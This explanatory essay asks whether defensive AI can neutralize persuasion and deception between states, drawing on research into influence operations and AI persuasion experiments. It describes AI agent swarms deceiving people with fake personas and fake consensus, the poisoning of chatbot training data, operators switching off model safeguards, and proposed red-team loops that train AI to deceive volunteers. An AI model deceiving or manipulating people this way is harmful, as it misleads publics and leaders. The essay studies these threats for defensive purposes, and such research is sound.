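# Whether defensive AI would neutralize persuasion and deception between states

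## What a contest of influence between states is, and what neutralizing it would mean

States have long tried to change what people in other countries believe and do. Governments argue their case in public and broadcast across borders, and their intelligence services plant rumors and forge documents. An organized effort of this kind by one state against the people of another is an influence operation, and many are covert. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines influence operations as covert or deceptive efforts to sway a target audience, a definition that covers both true and false messages.

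Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and video on request, makes these operations cheaper. A propaganda office that once needed fluent writers for each target country can now produce posts in bulk, vary the wording so no two look copied, and hold conversations with individual readers. The software can also spot forgeries, check claims, warn people about a lie before they encounter it, and advise officials on what to believe. Researchers disagree about whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

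### Persuasion and deception

Persuasion means changing someone's belief or choice through communication, whether or not the content is true. Deception means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. A deceiver may lie outright, forge evidence, or palter, which means to mislead with individually true statements. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, treat deception as one kind of persuasion. In their scheme, persuasion works through a person's own reasoning and leaves room, in principle, to resist. Manipulation is persuasion that covertly exploits weaknesses in that reasoning, and deception is manipulation through false beliefs. They doubt that a clear line separates manipulation from honest argument, and give the selective use of facts as a hard case.

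A fact-checker can expose a forged letter but can do much less about an accurate, one-sided case for leaving an alliance. It is also unclear whether a free society should want to cancel the effect of such a case, since foreign governments are allowed to argue openly like anyone else.

Some influence operations make little attempt to change what people believe. Goldstein and colleagues describe influence operations as including efforts to stir up people who already agree and efforts to flood a discussion so that an unwelcome story gets less attention. They add that an operation can do damage by leading people to doubt genuine sources, even if it changes nobody's opinion on the subject.

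### Publics and leaders

Attackers reach a public through mass content and, increasingly, through conversation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the claim that the US government had created HIV in a laboratory. Goldstein and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which 27% of African Americans still believed it. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that ran fake social media accounts, used Facebook to organize a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic center in Houston. The effect in Houston is unusually easy to trace, because there would have been no protests without the agency.

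Leaders, here meaning heads of government, ministers, commanders and the intelligence services that inform them, are a different kind of target. Because there are few of them, an attacker can tailor an argument, forge evidence or impersonate a trusted colleague for a single recipient. The classic case is the Allied landings in Normandy in 1944. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) describes how a long disinformation campaign left the German military unsure where the landings would come, so it spread its forces across many plausible sites. The Allies only had to keep the German command uncertain, not convince it of one false belief.

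AI makes live impersonation practical. *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes a fake version of Singapore's prime minister that joined a Zoom call and helped thieves take US$3.8 million from a private individual. The case leaves open whether the same trick would get past a minister's staff, who can call back on a known line.

The two targets also differ in timing. *Cognitive Warfare* (Rushing, Hersch and Xu, 2026) separates attacks that work within minutes or days, such as those that confuse commanders and their staffs, from attacks that wear down trust and shift beliefs over weeks or years. Slow attacks can make way for fast ones by changing which sources people find credible. The paper would judge both kinds by whether they make decisions slower, more often wrong or less confident, and would give little weight to how many people saw a message. Its framework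 is conceptual and illustrated with an invented scenario, so it suggests what to measure but provides no measurements.

### Four stages of an attack

An attack on either kind of target has to pass through four stages: someone makes the content, the target sees it, the target believes it, and that belief changes a decision. Goldstein and colleagues use a similar chain for AI propaganda: a capable model must exist, the propagandist must have access to it, the output must spread, and the audience must believe it. A contest between states needs a further stage for the decision, because a leader may believe a forged report and still not act on it.

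AI developers control most of the defenses at the first stage. They can refuse requests for propaganda and close the accounts of people who make such requests. Open-weight models limit the effect of these defenses, because anyone can download such a model and run it where the developer can't monitor its use.

The second stage, getting content in front of people, may be the attacker's most expensive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that it often costs more than generating the content. Detection happens at this stage. Platforms look for synthetic media and coordinated fake accounts, then label or remove them. Provenance records (verifiable histories of where a picture or recording came from and how someone edited it) let a newsroom check a file before running it. The equivalent for a leader is authentication, in which staff confirm that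 a caller or document is genuine.

The main defenses at the third stage differ in timing. Fact-checking answers a claim after people have seen it, while prebunking, also called inoculation, comes before. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) divides prebunking into a warning that an attempt to mislead is coming and a refutation that exposes the trick.

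An AI adviser, a system that a leader or official relies on to assess information and options, can act at the third and fourth stages. It can point out reasons to doubt a report and assess whether the proposed response would still make sense if the report were false. A public has no single adviser of this kind, though the chatbots that voters consult come closest.

A defender can stop most attacks without stopping all of them at any one stage. If the defenses at each of the four stages stop half of the attacks that reach them, one attack in sixteen gets through. The real share is probably higher, because this calculation assumes that the stages fail independently, and a forgery good enough to get past a detector will probably fool a reader too.

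### The offense-defense balance

Scholars of war compare the two sides' efforts using the offense-defense balance. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann 1998) defines it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If conquest takes $3 million of attacking forces for each $1 million of defending ones, the balance is 3:1 and the defender has the advantage. The natural version for influence is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount of attacking effort. If undoing a $1 million campaign costs $3 million, offense has the advantage, and if it costs $300,000, defense does.

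Using a single ratio assumes that scale makes no difference, but Garfinkel and Dafoe show why it can. A wall along an entire border is far more than twice as effective as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go around the half-wall. France's Maginot Line left such a gap at the Belgian border, which Germany exploited in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done better in that war if both sides had had twice the resources.

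Their model of software flaws puts numbers on the idea. A system has N flaws. The attacker's effort A and the defender's effort D each uncover flaws at random, one per unit of effort, and the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. The expected number of usable flaws is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If there are ten flaws and the attacker and defender each invest two units of effort, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws. With five units each, the attacker can expect 2.5, with eight 1.6 again, and with ten none. Equal increases in investment therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. They suggest that AI may have the same effect as greater investment, because it multiplies what each side can do.

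It is uncertain whether influence follows the same curve. The model assumes a fixed number of flaws, but a propagandist can invent a new claim about each day's news. It also assumes that a flaw is closed once the defender finds it, but people can believe a rumor for decades after it is refuted, as happened with the HIV story. Both differences favor offense when the targets are publics. The model fits leaders somewhat better, since evidence reaches a head of government through a limited number of channels, and a well-funded service could plausibly guard most of them. Defenders reach the favorable end of the curve only if they invest, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues about companies facing cyberattacks.

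A deeper weakness of the balance is that cost is only one way to frame it. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists others, including the damage attacks do, the coercion they allow, the difficulty they add to everyone's daily work, and the stability of relations between states. He concludes that defining a single balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable. Different framings can lead to opposite conclusions. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. When offense has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be small, quick and cheap. Both states fare worst when offense has a moderate advantage, since they then spend heavily on arms and any war is large.

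Influence operations already show a split of this sort, with offense looking strong when measured by cost but much less so when measured by damage so far. Content is cheap to make and shifts opinions in experiments, yet Bengio and colleagues find little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or especially effective in the real world. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that attack usually takes less coordination than defense, with deepfakes (AI-made recordings of real people) as their example. They also hold that one AI system can favor offense in one domain and defense in another, which is a good reason to expect separate answers for publics and for leaders.

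### A test for "neutralized"

A defense neutralizes an attack if it brings the target's beliefs and decisions back to about where they would have been without the attack. Testing this requires measuring beliefs with no attack, with the attack alone, and with both the attack and the defense. The share neutralized is the amount by which the defense reduces the attack's effect on beliefs, divided by the effect of the attack alone.

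Suppose 51% of a country's voters would support a treaty if no one interfered. A foreign campaign cuts support by 8 points, to 43%. With a defense in place, the same campaign cuts support only to 49%. The defense has prevented 6 of the 8 points of loss, so it has neutralized 75% of the attack.

Cook and colleagues ran this comparison with 714 Americans, asking them what share of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. People who saw no misleading material estimated 68.9% on average. Those who read a mock news article that gave contrarian scientists equal space estimated 63.5%. Those who read the same article after learning how the tobacco industry had used staged debates to confuse the public estimated 70.0%. The defense offset the whole drop, and the extra 1.1 points is too small a difference to be meaningful with about 142 people in each group.

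The true level of agreement is about 97%, so a defense can neutralize an attack completely and still leave people badly misinformed. Another group read about the 97% agreement before seeing the article and gave an average estimate of 86.1%. This defense went well beyond neutralizing the article, because it persuaded people toward the truth.

Many experiments lack one of the three measurements. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk with chatbots instructed to change their political views. Without a defense, views moved about 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and a short warning that AI can argue selectively cut the movement by 48%. This resembles the treaty example, but every participant faced an attack, so there is no measurement of how views would have moved without one. The chatbot usually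 argued against the person's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, so some of the 8.4 points might have appeared without any persuasion. Because the warning was randomly assigned, we can be confident that it reduced the movement, but not about what share of the attack's effect it neutralized.

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually lack the no-attack measurement, so they rely on clicks and shares, which Goldstein and colleagues consider poor proxies for influence.

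Even a well-measured average can understate the effect of misinformation when the misinformation moves groups in opposite directions. In a second experiment by Cook and colleagues, misinformation made supporters of free markets less accepting of human-caused warming and people with little enthusiasm for free markets more accepting. These changes partly cancel out in the overall average.

Neutralizing most of an attack may still not change the outcome of a close vote. In the treaty example, the defense neutralized three quarters of the attack, and the treaty still fails, 49 to 51. Had the treaty started at 60%, the same attack would have failed even with no defense, since 52% would still have voted for it. The outcome also depends on how many voters the campaign reaches. If it reached only a tenth of voters and moved them as strongly, it would lower support by 0.8 points without the defense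 and 0.2 points with it, and the treaty would pass either way.

When the target is a single leader, there is no crowd to average over. If a forged intercept has a 40% chance of convincing a president that a neighbor's military exercise is the start of an invasion, and a good adviser cuts that chance to 10%, the adviser has neutralized 75% of the attack on average. But the president either mobilizes or does not, and an attacker can try again. Over ten independent attempts at 10% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. Lohn describes both sides of this problem in cyber conflict, where attackers need only one success but may have to get past every layer of defense to achieve it. A president with a competent staff, a skeptical intelligence service and a day to think has several such layers, but one who must decide within minutes may have only the adviser.

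## Four answers and the strongest case for each

A president with a competent staff has more layers of defense against deception than a voter scrolling through a phone. AI could strengthen these defenses or help attackers get past them. Some researchers expect defenders to gain more, and others expect attackers to. A third view is that the state with the more capable AI system will win, whether it is attacking or defending. A fourth is that AI will make little difference, because people's limited attention and trust constrain both attackers and defenders. Few writers hold any of these views without qualification, and several combine parts of two.

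### Defense prevails

The case for defense starts from the difficulty of keeping a lie consistent. A forged order to move a tank brigade has to match the ministry's format, the supposed author's habits, the brigade's fuel deliveries and whatever satellites photographed that week. A skeptic needs to find only one mismatch. A genuine order already matches, because the same events produced both the order and the other records.

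An AI system could compare a document with thousands of other records, while an overworked analyst might compare it with five. The individual checks can be weak. If a forgery has a 90% chance of passing any one check, and the checks are independent, it has a 12% chance of passing twenty and about a 0.5% chance of passing fifty. The forger's best response is to run the same checks first and fix any problems they reveal. The most valuable checks are therefore those the forger can't run in advance, such as comparing the document with classified files or calling its supposed author. Governments can run many such checks but ordinary readers can run few, so the argument is much stronger for leaders than for the public.

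Consistency checks don't catch messages that are accurate but manipulative, but a defender can try to expose the manipulative technique. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that points out manipulative tactics in the output of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. If a tactic works because the target fails to notice it, pointing it out should weaken it, while any good reasons in the message can still persuade the target.

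Defenders can also run test attacks on their own people. A laboratory would train one AI system to persuade volunteers of various claims, some true and some false. A second system would study the conversations in which volunteers came to believe something false, and describe the technique in terms people can understand and verify. A third would learn to flag that technique. The first system would then try again on volunteers who had the detector's help, which would push it toward new techniques, and the cycle would repeat. Software companies do much the same when they pay people to break into their systems and then fix the flaws they find. Testers have an advantage over real attackers because they can ask volunteers what they came to believe and why, while a foreign propagandist usually sees only clicks and replies.

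Such tests could also identify techniques that favor honest speakers. Flattery probably works about as well for a false claim as for a true one, but inviting the listener to look up a specific figure works much better when the figure is right. Once a detector can tell these techniques apart, an honest speaker has a reason to use the ones a liar can't copy, and a speaker who avoids them looks suspicious. In related work funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, *Proactive Defense* (2025) uses AI to detect persuasion attacks and to measure how well inoculation protects people against them.

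This research risks producing a catalogue of ways to persuade and deceive people. Anyone who steals it can use it at once, while the public stays vulnerable until most people have the training or the software. Bengio and colleagues warn of this problem for AI defenses in general. Work on defenses may also speed up the development of attacks, and nobody can reliably predict which side will gain more.

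Defenders gain a further advantage by pooling what they detect, just as attackers gain from repeated attempts. If ten allied governments each have an independent 10% chance of spotting a campaign, at least one of them will probably spot it and can warn the rest. Companies can share warnings too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Once OpenAI had published the name, any other platform could search for it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent "AI Influence Observatory" in which universities, NGOs and international bodies would standardize evidence and publish verified reports of incidents.

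None of these organizations or researchers predicts outright that defense will win. OpenAI and DARPA have built and funded AI defenses, but that shows only that they think the work is worthwhile.

### Offense prevails

Schroeder and colleagues propose defenses, but they also make one of the fullest cases that attackers are gaining. They describe malicious AI swarms, which are sets of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content. The agents adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts posted near-identical messages on a schedule, and platforms caught them because independent people rarely behave so similarly. A swarm can give each persona its own slang, photograph and posting rhythm, which leaves platforms much less similarity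 to detect.

In Schroeder and colleagues' scenario, a swarm maps a social network, identifies its communities and their beliefs, and places personas inside them. It tests many versions of a message and spreads whichever draws the best response. The personas can stay for a long time, gradually shifting what a community talks about and how.

The main harm they foresee is a fake consensus. People judge a claim partly by how many others seem to accept it, which is sensible when those others have made up their minds independently. Suppose each independent stranger who endorses a claim raises a reader's odds that it is true by 20%. Twenty such strangers raise the odds about 38-fold. But if one operator runs all twenty accounts, the reader has heard from a single source and should raise the odds by 20% at most. The reader is deceived about how many separate people hold the view. The argument from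 consistency does not help here, because each post may be only an opinion, which no fact-checker can refute.

An attacker who only wants to spread doubt has an even easier task, because a defender can prove that every fake is fake and still fail to stop the doubt. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some attackers may welcome exposure, since news of a fake campaign gives people another reason to distrust what they read. People may then accuse real users of being bots. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) describes a crisis of authenticity and trust that hostile influence operations both cause and benefit from.

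Attackers may also succeed without changing anyone's beliefs. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) present an interview with Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, who think Russia now tries mainly to change what people talk about. Linvill and Warren followed eleven invented stories about the supposed extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, including one in which his wife bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewelry. In the week after a story appeared, it accounted for an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy on the social network X. The researchers counted posts by keyword, so the figure would include posts that mocked a story as well as posts by people who believed it. Linvill argues that the effect can still reach policymakers, who take the conversation as a sign of what the public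 thinks. If he is right, an attack on the public can also mislead leaders, even if they never see a forged document themselves.

Attackers also choose the time and the topic, and they need only one good opportunity, so a defender has to watch every topic every day. *Channeling Augustus*, an essay by Yayboke for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the audience and timing of a message matter as much as its content. Yayboke proposes having AI agents find the influential websites and voices in a target country and submit the list to humans for approval. Other agents would then monitor those sources, summarize them, flag changes and suggest when and where to release a message.

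Yayboke concludes that the United States should attack more, but never target its own population or use content that encourages harm to civilians. He also concedes that censorship makes China, Russia and Iran hard to penetrate. If offense prevails, it may therefore prevail mostly against open societies.

The simplest part of the case is that AI makes persuasion operations cheap. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, argues that an automated operation could run on a single laptop, in any language and at any hour, without leaving a clear trail to its operator. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) quotes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, as saying that propagandists now work at a speed and scale "that we've never seen before". Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*,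 describe operations by Iran, China and groups in Israel in which hundreds of AI agents opened fake accounts and filled them with false posts, with minimal human involvement. These campaigns were crude, and although they show that AI can now run an operation from start to finish, they don't show that anyone believed the posts.

Schroeder and colleagues give reasons to doubt that defenders could answer with swarms of their own. Social media often rewards outrage and fear more than careful correction. Honest defenders can't impersonate people or exploit their emotions, so they give up the attackers' best methods. A flood of defensive messages could also drown out human voices, and a government with such a tool might turn it on its critics. Schroeder and colleagues would therefore use defensive agents sparingly, with clear labels and independent oversight, and only after someone has verified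 an attack.

Attackers can also corrupt the defenders' tools. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network probably aims to get these articles into the training data of AI systems. A chatbot trained on them may repeat their claims when a reader asks it to check a rumor.

Most of these arguments concern the public. The closest argument about leaders is Edward Geist's, that AI favors those who deceive commanders over those who try to see through the deception. Schroeder and colleagues say the harm swarms do to democracy will depend on whether platforms keep rewarding coordinated messages of unknown origin. In their view, technical defenses aim to make attacks more expensive and easier to discover, since nobody can stop them all.

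### The stronger model prevails

Attackers and defenders need many of the same abilities, such as understanding an audience, finding arguments that appeal to it and spotting weaknesses in what the other side has said. If those abilities decide the contest, the state with the most capable AI system should win whether it is attacking or defending, and it will matter less whose message is true.

This view assumes that persuasion could become much more effective, which is plausible. Some approaches work only on certain kinds of people, and only after long trial and error. An AI system that learns from millions of conversations might discover which opening and which concession will win over a retired engineer who distrusts newspapers, while no human propagandist holds enough conversations to learn this. Small advantages can also compound. If a better tool makes people pass a message on 10% more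 often, the tenth round of sharing will be about 2.6 times as large as it would otherwise be.

An early lead could also widen. A government or movement with more users collects more conversations, which it can use to improve its tools and attract still more users. The balance between rival ideologies might stay roughly where it is if every side had equally good tools, but if some had better tools, a few ideologies would probably grow at the expense of the rest.

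Records of people's conversations with chatbots would then become a strategic asset. A government could study its own citizens' records to strengthen their loyalty, and a rival that obtained them could use them to weaken that loyalty. A country whose people rely on a rival's chatbots would give that rival these records every day.

A capability gap could matter even more when a leader relies on an AI adviser. A weaker adviser might miss a deception designed by a stronger system. If attackers can steal the adviser, or if it is an open-weight model, they can test forged reports on their own copy in private until one fools it, which they can't do with a human leader. A leader who relies heavily on an AI adviser may therefore be easier to deceive in one respect than a leader who has none, unless human staff make their own checks.

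Yayboke comes close to this third view. He writes that American defenses must always be better than rivals' attacks, and he expects American talent, technology and investment to let the country win without copying its rivals' methods.

Olejnik instead expects that every participant in an election or referendum will soon use these tools, so that access becomes roughly equal and the outcome depends on how each side uses them. He also thinks attackers may prefer a weaker open-weight model to the strongest one, because the company that hosts the strongest can detect them and cut them off. The campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues describe fit this prediction, since the operators used freely available Chinese models and had switched off the safeguards in most cases.

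The third view also weakens if persuasion has a ceiling. Once several countries have systems that persuade about as well as anything can, a further lead gives a country little advantage. A lead in detecting or designing forgeries might still matter, so the answer could differ between a contest for public opinion and an attempt to fool an intelligence service.

### AI decides little

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that AI might change little. For AI-made misinformation to sway an election, they say, AI would have to help producers of misinformation more than producers of reliable information, people would have to see the misinformation, and it would have to persuade them. They grant the first condition for the sake of argument and dispute the other two.

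Attention is the main bottleneck. People already face more messages during an election than they can read, so another million posts may go unseen. Simon and Altay argue that demand matters more than supply. The people who consume most of the misinformation go looking for it, and they find plenty without AI. More supply would increase consumption only if some of that demand were unmet.

Viewers judge a video partly by its source, which limits the value of more realistic fakes. A poor-quality video shared by the BBC is more convincing than a flawless one from an unknown account, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve the picture but can do little for the sender's reputation. Propagandists have also long had easier methods, such as putting a false caption on a real photograph, and these work well enough when the audience wants to believe the story.

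Many voters also form an attachment to a party early in life and judge new information through it. A campaign that tailors messages to individuals needs current data about them and still has to pay to reach them. Some researchers worry that people will trust AI companions as they trust close friends. Simon and Altay reply that even long-term romantic partners seem to change each other's politics only slightly, and they see little reason to expect a chatbot to have more influence.

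These limits apply to defenders too. A correction also has to win people's attention, and it may come from a source they distrust. Simon and Altay point out that fact-checks reliably reduce false beliefs but have a negligible effect on how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. They expect people who dislike a chatbot's answers to dismiss it as biased, as many conspiracy theorists dismiss Wikipedia. On this view, even a perfect defense might change very little, because the attack had little effect.

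Other researchers have reached similar conclusions by examining the content. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor analyzed 78 pieces of AI-made political content and found that much of it was not deceptive, according to Reason's *AI Isn't Destabilizing Elections*. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) report in *Cheap Tricks* that AI has made influence operations faster and larger, though researchers had expected it to make them more sophisticated.

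Renée DiResta, who has studied influence operations for years, is more cautious. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), she accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, and describes Iranian state propagandists who used the AI model Claude to draft the doctrine behind theirs. But she considers the effect on public opinion an open question. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (2026), her account of American military campaigns, illustrates how attention is a bottleneck. The Pentagon bought advertisements to reach millions of people, and some of them responded with Community Notes, corrections that X users write for one another, or by appealing to X's chatbot, Grok.

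Supporters of offense reply that attackers can borrow trust. Linvill says that Russia spreads its invented stories through social media influencers, much as a marketing company would, so communities hear the claims from people they already follow. A swarm persona might also build its own following over time. Simon and Altay themselves observe that people immediately accepted that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022 because sources they trusted agreed. An attacker who fooled several trusted sources at once could exploit the same habit.

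The two camps also interpret past campaigns differently. Schroeder and colleagues report that in the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Simon and Altay's side sees this as the usual result of mass persuasion. Schroeder and colleagues blame the cost and slow pace of relying on human staff, which AI removes. They add that the agency also wanted to sow distrust, so its effect on votes does not fully measure its success.

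Simon and Altay limit their argument to elections in broadly democratic countries, and they allow that AI content could have more effect in a data void, a topic on which little reliable information exists yet. International crises often begin in data voids. The limits on persuasion that Simon and Altay describe also mostly disappear when the target is a leader. A head of government gives an urgent intelligence report full attention and normally trusts the service that sent it. Party loyalty has little effect on whether a leader believes a report that a neighbor has moved its missiles.

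Simon has since moved some way toward the worry about doubt. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he accepts that recent chatbots can change people's opinions in experiments but still thinks AI is unlikely to swing elections in the near future. He worries more that careless use of AI by governments, political parties and news organizations could erode trust in all of them. A population that distrusts its own institutions would be harder to defend against foreign influence, even if no foreign campaign had caused the distrust.

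### The questions of fact that divide them

All four answers depend on how cheaply and strongly AI persuades people in ordinary life. If the effect is tiny, the fourth answer is right about the general public, and the other disputes matter mainly for leaders. If it is substantial, the four answers differ on six further questions.

- Does truth have an advantage when AI argues for both sides? The case for defense needs honest persuaders to go further with the same effort. The third answer needs any such advantage to be smaller than the effect of a better model. Formal models of competing persuaders give some guidance on when rivalry brings out the truth.
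- Can detection keep up with generation? Optimists rely on checks that attackers can't rehearse. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train their swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements, which would leave detectors with fewer clues and more false alarms.
- Do corrections and warnings arrive in time? A perfect refutation is of little use after the vote or the missile launch. A warning can come earlier, but the defender has to guess the topic or teach people to recognize a technique, and too many warnings may make people distrust accurate news.
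- Can staff, procedures and AI advisers shield leaders? Much depends on how long a leader has to decide, and on whether the adviser checks independent evidence or reads the same forged reports as everyone else.
- Does a gap in capability decide the contest? It does if skill at persuasion or deception keeps paying off as models improve. It does not if freely available models are already good enough for most attacks and most defenses.
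- Will states deploy the defenses they have? Axios reported in August 2025 that the US government was pulling back from debunking influence campaigns even as AI accelerated them. Schroeder and colleagues add that politicians who mislead voters themselves have little reason to restrict the tools, and that fake accounts inflate the engagement figures from which platforms earn their revenue.

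## How cheap and how strong AI persuasion is

In typed conversation, recent AI systems change people's minds more than skilled humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the work. Such conversations cost an AI's operator very little, but most of the effect wears off within months, and the researchers had to pay people to take part.

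### AI against skilled humans

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Software randomly paired each person with an AI or a human, without telling them which. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Orchinik and Rand's experiment on warnings lacked this comparison.

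Hackenburg and colleagues tried hard to find humans who could compete with AI. They ran a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited the best performers back. They hired professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. They also recruited elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions and did about eight hours of paid research. The top persuader in every group except the random laypeople won £1,000.

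| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points on average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The most persuasive of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, below the AI average.

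Coaching helped the humans a little, if at all. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practice against it, see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which may be due to chance, and AI still led them by 4.1 points.

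In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. People gave 6.6 pence more than a control group after talking with these persuaders, and 21.3 pence more after talking with the AI. AI's advantage therefore extends to a real choice, though only £1 was at stake.

All of this took place in writing, which suits AI better than canvassers used to speaking. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that humans may do better by voice or in person. They also tested only persuasion by strangers, and a message from a friend can be unusually effective.

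### Why AI wins these conversations

The likeliest reason for AI's lead is volume. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. The AI systems answered in under a second with 294 words on average, which left room for about 37 checkable factual claims in a conversation. The debaters made about three. (Coaching added about 1.6 claims, an increase of 54%, which implies a starting point of about three.)

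To test this explanation, the researchers held some of the AI persuaders to a debater's pace and message length, about 92 seconds between messages and about 55 words in each. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI and tied with the coached debaters. On a 100-point scale, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they learned each fell by nearly 12 points, while their sense that the partner understood them fell by only about 7. The conversations had just as many turns, so AI's lead does not come from keeping people talking.

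Across 13 conditions in the first two experiments, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The count of all claims predicted the effect better than the count of accurate ones, which hints that false claims may persuade about as well as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument a particular person cares about. People may also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

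The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. The coached debaters made four or five claims per conversation but did as well as a slowed AI that made 12. They may have chosen better claims, or people may have responded to something else in how they wrote. The experiment also slowed the AI's messages and shortened them at the same time, so it can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of length.

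Even so, the result suggests that a messaging platform might remove about 4 of AI's 13 points by capping the length and speed of replies from unfamiliar accounts. The cap would inconvenience honest users too, and an attacker could respond by spreading the conversation over more messages.

### A second measurement

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with existing political campaign advertisements. The study tested seven models from four American companies on 19,145 people. Chatbots arguing that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents raised support by 20.3 percentage points relative to a control group, while an advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. Chatbots arguing against a higher federal minimum wage had an effect of 13.6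 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement from an earlier experiment.

These figures measure how many people end up on one side of a question, so they don't translate directly into points on the 0–100 scale that Hackenburg and colleagues used. People also spent more time with the chatbots than with the advertisements. But two teams with different participants, issues and human rivals have found that recent AI beats established methods of persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reported earlier experiments in which older models were only about as persuasive as campaign advertisements.

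In the larger of the two 2026 experiments, no chatbot refused to argue its assigned side. An attacker who wants ordinary political arguments without obvious lies may therefore have no safeguards to get around.

The two teams disagree about the cause. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI persuaders to rely on information because that instruction had worked best in earlier research. Chen, Kalla and Le reused the instruction and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly, but it nearly halved the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5, from 20.4 points to 11.0. People moved further in conversations with more calls to action, such as urging them to phone a representative, but not in conversations with more sources and numbers. However, a chatbot may urge action only once someone already seems convinced.

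The test of the slowed AI is better evidence than these correlations because the researchers assigned people to it at random. It gives good reason to think that long, fast replies help the AI persuade people. The evidence that facts are what makes it persuasive is weaker.

### How long the effect lasts

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again in September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversations to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave from a new £1 bonus.

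At least part of the original effect was probably real persuasion, because 1.9 points of it remained months later, and someone who had changed an answer only to please the researchers would have had little reason to stick to it that long.

Much of the loss seems to come early. In one of Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a chatbot's effect on views about immigration had shrunk to 57% of its original size after five weeks. At that rate, less than 1% would have remained after ten months. The later follow-up found about 15% remaining, which suggests that the decline slows and a small part of the effect lasts, though the two studies differ too much to estimate a precise curve.

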